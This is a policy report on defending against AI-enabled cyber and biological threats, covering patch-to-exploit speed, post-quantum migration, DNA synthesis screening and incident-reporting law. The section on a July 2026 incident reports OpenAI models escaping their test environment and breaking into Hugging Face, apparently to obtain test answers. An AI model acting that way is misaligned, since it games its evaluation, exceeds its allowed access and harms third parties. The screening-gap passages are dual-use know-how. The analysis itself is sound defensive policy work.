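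Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, to Claude Mythos Preview, which turned them into eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The slowest took 5.7 hours, Axios reported. Real attackers have also been fast, using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure and a flaw in a program called Marimo in under ten hours, according to Digital Today.

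| Defenders | Time |
|---|---|
| Customary limit for fixing a reported flaw | 90 days |
| PHP, from the August report to a released fix | 71 days |
| Firefox and Chrome, between updates | 7 days |

| Attackers | Time |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, to attack Firefox using published fixes | 12 hours to 2 days |
| Langflow, from disclosure to a real attack | 20 hours |
| Marimo, from disclosure to a real attack | 9 hours 41 minutes |
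| Mythos Preview, slowest Windows attack built from a fix | 5.7 hours |

If a browser fix becomes public on a Monday and reaches users the next Monday, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days to use it. If the browser maker shipped updates every two days, that attacker would have no time to use it, though one who needed 12 hours would still have a day and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, delivering them to users faster, and avoiding simultaneous fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. When an open-source project keeps a fix private, fewer people can check it for mistakes, and fixes do sometimes contain them, as PHP's incomplete October fix showed.

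### Replacing cryptography before someone breaks it

A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption is harder to fix than a software bug, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use different mathematics.

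Few measures are as clearly worthwhile, whether or not AI codebreaking ability spreads, as switching to post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most secure connections now use. A spy agency can store encrypted traffic today and read it once it has such a computer, so governments and companies had begun switching before any AI found weaknesses in the current methods. The switch protects against quantum computers even if AI codebreaking ability stays with a few companies, and if that ability spreads, the switch also removes the weaknesses that the AI models found.

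The AI findings mainly bring forward the deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for faster migration. If open models trail the leading ones in this kind of mathematics by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, some might find the same weaknesses around the time the two companies finish. This estimate is rough, because hacking tests are weak evidence of ability in mathematical research. Many hospitals, banks and small businesses will probably take longer to migrate than the two companies, which learned of the problem first.

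The new methods can also be attacked. In July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its researchers used Mythos Preview to substantially weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. No production system was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was good because the world is choosing its new methods now, and those that survive AI attacks will deserve more confidence. An organization that hurries should stick to the finished standards and build its systems so that it can change methods again. A rushed switch can also lock out customers or break old equipment, so hurrying could prove wasteful even though the switch itself is worthwhile.

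### Whether automated flaw-finding favors defenders

The best evidence for optimism about software defense comes from Firefox. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high in severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). If that holds, the number of serious flaws in a program may be limited, and a developer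 with enough computing power could find and fix most of them.

Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails, have long been free for anyone to download. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these tools became mainly defensive because defenders funded their development and had deeper access to the software under test. But they concede that the internet's early years were painful. Teenagers with new tools knocked major shopping sites and search engines offline before defenses caught up.

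Early in 2026, defenders also seemed to have a cost advantage. Anthropic spent about $4,000 running Opus 4.6 several hundred times to try to turn Firefox flaws into attacks. The model succeeded twice, in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have since made exploitation much easier, so the advantage was partly specific to that generation of models.

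In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees with Holley that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. To see why that assumption matters, suppose a program has 300 flaws that a certain model can find, and its developer uses the model to find and fix 270. Most users install the fixes and are left with 30 such flaws. A clinic that never installs them still has all 300, and it is less safe than before because attackers can study the published fixes for 270 of them.

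Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not patched, Axios reported in June. So the optimists are probably right about browsers, phones and large cloud services, which update quickly, and the pessimists are right about organizations that update slowly. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk.

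AI might eventually help organizations that are slow to update their software. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that an organization could use AI agents to find and repair flaws in products it has bought, without waiting for the vendor. This would be most valuable for software whose maker has gone out of business. But a hospital that did this would be responsible for a repair nobody else had tested, so the approach suits a scheduling system better than a machine that doses patients.

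### How far hardening is a "no regret" policy

Narayanan and Kapoor list defenses against known risks among their "no regret" policies. Hardening is close to a no-regret policy, but it can cost a lot, and parts of it can do harm.

Searching software for flaws costs far less than replacing old equipment. At Epoch AI's price of $1,000 per version, a browser maker that already had the test setup could attack each of its weekly releases for about $52,000 a year. Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, by contrast, took a $5 billion program.

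Replacing an old system to prevent attacks that would never have happened usually wastes less than the new system's full price, because most old systems need replacing eventually. Suppose a water utility spends $2 million on a new control system 15 years into the old one's expected 20-year life. If no one would have attacked the old system, the utility has lost a quarter of that system's life, worth about $500,000 if it cost the same as the new one. But the utility also gets a more reliable system five years early.

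Funding alone cannot quickly supply people who understand an old program. Only a few developers knew PHP's core well enough to repair the memory flaw, and they had other duties. A government that pays for AI audits but not for maintainers will mostly add to the backlog of unresolved bug reports. Maintainers' knowledge takes years to build and is useful even if no new AI threat appears, which is a reason to start funding them early.

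A program that finds flaws faster than users can install fixes may leave the slowest users worse off, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. The danger is small while only a few experts can turn a fix into an attack. It is largest if dangerous capabilities spread and anyone with an open model can do so, which is also when hardening is otherwise most valuable. Leaving the flaws alone is a poor alternative, because attackers with the same models will find many of them anyway. Governments can reduce the harm by also funding installation, for example by paying a regional team to update the systems of small hospitals.

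**Dependence on a few AI companies.** PHP's maintainers learned how dangerous a flaw in PHP was through a program that OpenAI controls, and in June Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a government order. AI tools can also cause damage. In July OpenAI's models accidentally broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

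The PHP project limits its dependence on any one supplier. It has used Claude Mythos and OpenAI's tools, and firms such as Calif and Trail of Bits have audited its code separately. A hospital could not manage that many suppliers. A public program that buys AI security tools for hospitals could instead require that each tool can be replaced with another company's model and that each hospital keeps the records of flaws found in its systems.

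## Hardening against biological attack

Someone who gets an AI model's help with a pathogen still needs biological material, equipment and the hands-on skill to carry out long laboratory procedures that often fail. They then have to produce the agent in quantity and spread it. Governments can make each step harder and limit the harm if an attacker completes them all. These defenses act late in the chain from development to impact, so most of them work however many people can ask a model for advice.

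### The steps between advice and an attack

An attacker can take a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory, or try to build one from synthetic DNA. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass an FBI security check. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. US border agents are a weaker barrier. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that they can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it.

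Equipment is harder to control, because universities, vaccine makers and breweries use much of the same machinery. More than 40 governments coordinate their export licenses for items such as large fermenters through the Australia Group. These controls probably hinder a state program more than a small cell. Someone without a laboratory can also pay a contract research company or an automated lab to do the work. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes a new program at the nonprofit Sentinel Bio to secure these services, along with materials such as live pathogens.

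Attacks have failed before because the attackers lacked practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo nerve gas attack, sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in 1993 but is not known to have infected anyone, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

A biological attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chances of the steps multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of getting the material, a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 25% chance of spreading the result effectively. The attack then has a 1% chance of success. If AI doubles the chance of laboratory success, that rises to 2%, and a measure that halves the chance of getting the material brings it back to 1%. A government can therefore offset AI's help at one step by tightening controls on another that AI barely affects. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out retries by a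 patient attacker.

### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

AI might weaken the skill barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this possibility. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goals but not the methods.

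In a study by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

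The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

The trial's results are less reassuring than they first appear. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, by supplying a complete laboratory and materials and splitting the project into separate tasks.

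Two smaller studies fit the same pattern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. The difference between the AI and internet groups was too small to be reliable. The effect was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They still did worse than the models alone, so part of the obstacle was how the novices used the models.

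### How far the trials apply to late 2026

Participants in the Boston trial mostly used models released by June 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. These models already did well on tests, and METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A higher test score in 2026 is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a model would help more in the laboratory.

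Other changes matter more. Novices in the trial struggled most where the models had to design DNA correctly, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software, finds that leading models now match or exceed experts on such work. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to successfully assemble DNA. Robots reduce the need for manual skill, but only for people who have access to one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from purchased DNA.

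Anthropic and OpenAI now assume that their models could help an attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies its release) treats the model as possibly able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known weapons. Anthropic calls this judgment conservative because it could not settle the question. OpenAI treats the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

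Anthropic's biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers also caught guessed dose figures and errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model's advice were more likely to catch its mistakes, which suggests that people with some training gain more from a model than novices do. An earlier Anthropic planning exercise is consistent with this. PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and public laboratory trials have tested only novices.

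Open models are the most worrying case, since users can remove their safeguards. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with the open Chinese model Kimi K3 by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices with Beam scored lower than those with Kimi K3. The sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans, but comparing a new model with one people can already download is the right test for a release decision. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

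For late 2026, the Boston result is best read as a rough minimum. The upper limit of 2.6 applies to the people and models in that trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case. Trials will also keep lagging behind new models. This one finished laboratory work in August 2025 and was published in February 2026, after several newer models had come out.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory performance, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. This less-than-proportional increase is consistent with an attack having several other hard steps.

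### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA online. A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, a specialist asks what the customer wants the DNA for, and the company can refuse the order or report it. The company also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution. A vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus, so the customer check matters as much as the software.

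Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. A 2024 framework from the White House science office required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but relied largely on suppliers to attest that they did. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on November 5, 2026.

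*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes the new rules. Anyone spending federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The same purchasing rule covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the lab. New synthesizers must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years.

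Britain's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is not legally binding. The European Commission put screening into a biotechnology bill, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for mandatory screening in the United States.

| Place | Instrument | Who must comply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science money and the suppliers who want to sell to them | Privately funded buyers and their suppliers |
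| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Nobody, unless another rule or contract requires it | A supplier can ignore it |
| European Union | Commission proposal for a law | Nobody under the proposal until it becomes law and takes effect | Existing practice varies by supplier |

The American rule will lead to screening of customers it does not bind if suppliers decide that screening everyone is simpler than running two systems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also expects US market access requirements to encourage foreign companies to screen even without a treaty. A supplier that sells only to private customers has no such incentive and saves money by not screening.

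Several gaps remain even among the covered buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports criticisms that three American scientists made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that the policy exempts very short pieces of DNA, which a determined buyer could get from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it does not apply to benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part in time.

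Monrad and colleagues say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They are working on ways to screen shorter pieces and to secure benchtop machines. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines. They concede that screening may one day protect less than they had hoped, and say they would then move their effort elsewhere.

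AI can also disguise a dangerous sequence. In a study published in Science in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI design tools to alter the sequences of proteins of concern, including toxins. Computer predictions suggested the altered proteins might still work, but some screening tools missed many of them. The researchers told the screening tools' developers before publishing, and after an update the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful.

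That episode resembles the repair of a software flaw, and it went well because defenders found the weakness. They will need to make more such repairs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA to get past screening. Google DeepMind has tried marking AI-designed proteins with a hidden watermark that a screener could recognize, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A watermark can help honest users prove where a design came from, but an attacker can choose a design tool that doesn't add one.

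By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If an attacker chose a company at random, the chance of detection would then be about 72% (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which companies did not screen would face almost no chance of detection, so Sentinel Bio wants enough secrecy to keep weak suppliers hard to identify. The American policy conflicts with this because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers so that researchers know where to buy, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict.

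Bills in Congress would make gene synthesis screening mandatory. One of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, would require every company selling to American customers to screen, with audits and simulated attacks to check them, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June open letter that the trade publication GEN reported (2026). Major American synthesis companies also support a law covering the whole market, which makes sense because companies that screen now compete with others that skip the expense. Hopkins warns, though, that companies could gain too much influence over the rules.

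Screening is worth having whether or not dangerous capabilities spread. If they stay scarce, screening still obstructs trained biologists who don't need AI. If they spread, more people will attempt the early steps, and many of them will be amateurs who depend on ordinary suppliers. Screening causes honest researchers some delay and paperwork. It will become less useful as machines and assembly methods improve, which is a reason to finish putting it in place quickly and not to rely on it alone.

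### Limiting the harm after a release

Earlier detection gives every other defense more time. If infections double every four days, a health agency that notices an outbreak two weeks earlier begins its response with about one-eleventh as many people infected. Testing sewage can give early warning because infected people shed many kinds of virus before they see a doctor, or without ever feeling ill. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered extra vaccine doses to young children although no one there had been paralyzed. Most sewage tests look for particular viruses. Broader genetic sequencing of samples could detect an engineered pathogen that nobody thought to test for, but it costs more and produces more false alarms.

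Reusable respirators and better hospital ventilation help protect people from an airborne pathogen even before anyone has identified it. If respirators cost $50 each, a country could equip ten million health, food and power workers for $500 million. Equipping these workers matters most because basic services could collapse if they stayed home during a severe outbreak.

Vaccines and treatments take time to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first fully tested vaccines that December. Designing a vaccine took days, but testing and manufacturing it took most of the year, even with years of earlier research on related viruses. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting that goal would require factories on standby, trials that governments have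 approved in advance, and prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses.

AI can help with some of this work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand defenses deserves at least as much attention as the threat. In one Anthropic exercise, five small teams had 16 hours to devise a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But faster design shortens what was already the quickest stage of vaccine development. Hendrycks and colleagues' concern that cures come slowly therefore still holds, and it strengthens the case for respirators, ventilation and detection because these can be used before a cure exists.

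### A program that pays without AI

Natural outbreaks make most of this spending worthwhile even if AI never helps an attacker. The White House's 2021 plan *American Pandemic Preparedness* asked for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. More than half was for vaccines and treatments, and the rest included tests, early warning and protective equipment. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half in lost output and the rest in deaths and ill health.

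If another pandemic on that scale has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance over ten years is about 9.6% and the expected loss is about $1.5 trillion. The program would pay for itself by preventing a little over 4% of that loss, or under 9% if only lost output counts. If AI-enabled attacks added another 1% a year, the program would need to prevent only about 2% of the larger expected loss. The AI threat therefore strengthens the case for the program, but a government that thinks the threat is exaggerated should still want it. Gronvall makes a similar argument for spending more on vaccines and hospital readiness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

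Some of these measures do little against natural outbreaks. A vaccine against smallpox, which no longer circulates, is useful mainly against an attack or an accident. DNA screening does nothing about a virus that jumps from an animal to a person. These measures need a separate justification, which is fairly easy to give for screening because it costs little.

### Lead times, budget cuts and dangerous research

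A program that takes seven to ten years would finish in the mid-2030s if it began in 2027. If open models gain the ability to help with pathogens as quickly as they gained hacking skill, the program will finish too late, which strengthens the case for limiting access to biology models. Anthropic already restricts the version of its latest model without the public's biology safeguards to vetted biomedical organizations, which must apply for it. Governments can also start with quicker measures, such as buying respirators, which takes months rather than the years needed to build a vaccine factory.

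Money is at least as big an obstacle as time. Congress never funded the 2021 plan as a whole. Federal grants for emergency preparedness at state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation, according to the nonprofit Trust for America's Health. The federal government gave out most of the N95 masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had replaced few of them when Covid arrived. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind scientists can redesign fastest.

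When preparedness works, nothing happens for years, so its budget looks like a good place to save. Cuts also weaken the calculation above, which assumes that a country keeps the program running until a pandemic comes. A government that pays for five years and then stops may have little left but expired masks. Spending with an everyday use is more likely to last. Hospitals need good ventilation every winter, and a factory that makes seasonal flu vaccine keeps its staff trained and its equipment working.

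Some research meant to prepare for pandemics can itself cause one. In 2011 two laboratories reported altering bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which they said would help scientists recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics answered that an accident, a theft or a published method could start a pandemic. The US government stopped paying for several such projects from 2014 to 2017, and the executive order that led to the new DNA policy also restricted funding for this kind of research.

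Insiders are a danger too. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the country's biodefense program supplied both the material and the skill for the attack. Expanding biodefense research gives more people access to such material and skills.

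The spread of AI makes it riskier to publish research on making viruses more dangerous. Few people used to be able to follow a published recipe for such a virus, but if capable models can guide readers through the work, many more will be able to. Governments can leave out the riskiest experiments and still keep most of the biodefense program, because respirators, ventilation, sewage testing and spare vaccine factories don't require anyone to make a pathogen more dangerous.

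## Incident reporting and early warning

Incident reporting is the set of rules and channels that carry warning signs to people who can act on them. Detecting an unfamiliar virus in sewage, a strange login at a water utility or a suspicious DNA order is useless unless someone who can respond hears about it. Reporting prevents little by itself, but it speeds up the other measures. It also helps a government find out whether dangerous capabilities are spreading, which any adaptive policy depends on.

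### From an event to a warning

The response to the 2001 anthrax letters shows how noticing an event, deciding to report it to an authority, analyzing it and issuing a warning fit together. On October 2, Larry Bush, an infectious disease doctor in Florida, suspected anthrax in a newly admitted patient and called the county health department before any laboratory had confirmed the disease. Tests confirmed it two days later. Federal investigators went to Florida, and health officials told doctors around the country what to look for.

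Later that month, officials in Washington wrongly assumed that a sealed envelope could not infect the people who sorted it. They gave postal workers no antibiotics until some were already ill, and two of the workers died.

Bush's report concerned harm that had already happened. Such reports are hard to dispute, but they come too late for the first victims. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are more common, and people can learn many of the same lessons from them. Aviation has the best-known system for collecting them. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports, often about their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Without that protection, few pilots would report their errors.

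AI developers can also warn of a danger before an incident occurs. If tests show that an unreleased model can do something no earlier model could, the results are a forecast of what attackers will be able to do once comparable models spread. Forecasts give defenders more time to prepare than other reports do, but they are also the easiest to ignore.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block such work switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

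| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion and reports it to law enforcement |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI discloses that the models also got into a few accounts on other services |
| July 29 | OpenAI says that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, will assess the models' behavior |

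Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in flagged by AI software that sorts the company's security alerts. Staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether a victim or an attacker submits it. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually take. This also kept the attack data and the passwords in it from leaving the company.

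Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and access keys, and advised users to replace theirs. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an attack happens, but did not argue that closed models should drop their safeguards. Most hospitals can't run their own model, so AI companies should also approve security teams in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted security users only after the break-in.

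OpenAI's security team had noticed the activity separately, though the company's July 21 announcement doesn't give a date. Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. OpenAI (2026) says it told the maker of the software its models had exploited, began notifying the owners of the other accounts, and briefed its own Safety and Security Committee. It names no government agency among those it informed. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face, and expected the case to raise questions about disclosure standards.

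Outsiders wanted OpenAI to disclose more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Toner as saying that OpenAI should share far more so that others could learn from the case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted the details released for the industry to study and $100 million of computing power for cyber defense, according to *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (ITPro, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by July 29 Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post.

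OpenAI's later full review, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behavior as unsafe. OpenAI had left those safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. The company now plans to monitor its research systems more closely and centralize its incident response.

The first account also covered only a small part of what had happened. On July 28 OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that by October, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia over the year. A rule that requires only one report would miss much of what a company learns afterwards.

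Within days, Congress had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on July 23 in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. That power would probably have changed little in this case. To use it during the break-in, officials would have needed to know whose model was responsible, and even Hugging Face didn't know that on July 16. By the time the public found out, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased prototype involved. A kill switch therefore can't work faster than the reporting it depends on, and it can't reach copies of an open-weight model.

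### What the AI laws require

Of the two American state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force in late 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
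| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What counts | "Critical safety incidents" | The same term, with the same definition of catastrophic risk | "Serious incidents," such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |
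| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives it | The Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in an emergency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives more exact deadlines for the European reporting duty. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other harm, with updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the problem.

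The July incident shows how narrow California's definition is. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No reports describe injuries or losses on that scale at Hugging Face.

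The definition's only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior are exempt. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not escape, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption applies. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, says a different gap, the 10^26 threshold, left the incident outside regulation altogether. Either way, the law captures few near misses, even though governments could learn from them with the least harm.

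The 15-day deadline is also slow. OpenAI's public announcement came well within 15 days of Hugging Face's disclosure. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and New York will give them 72 hours. But according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

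Members of the public can report under both state laws, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. But Californians can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators may be partly redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The state may share reports with the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

The blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of reported incidents that leaves out company names. The first isn't due until 2027, so the public has no official count yet for the law's first year.

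### Cyber incidents in critical infrastructure

American law puts a separate reporting duty on victims of cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, operators of power systems, hospitals and similar services will have to report a serious attack to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty begins when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. Banks must already tell their federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours.

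For misuse of AI, requiring victims to report attacks has a large advantage over the AI laws. A hospital that loses its patient records in an attack has to report it whether the criminals used a closed model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. CISA's proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, but it would leave out most small clinics and local businesses, which often have the weakest defenses. It would include general hospitals only if they have at least 100 beds or a special federal status for serving remote areas.

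### Misuse that developers cannot see

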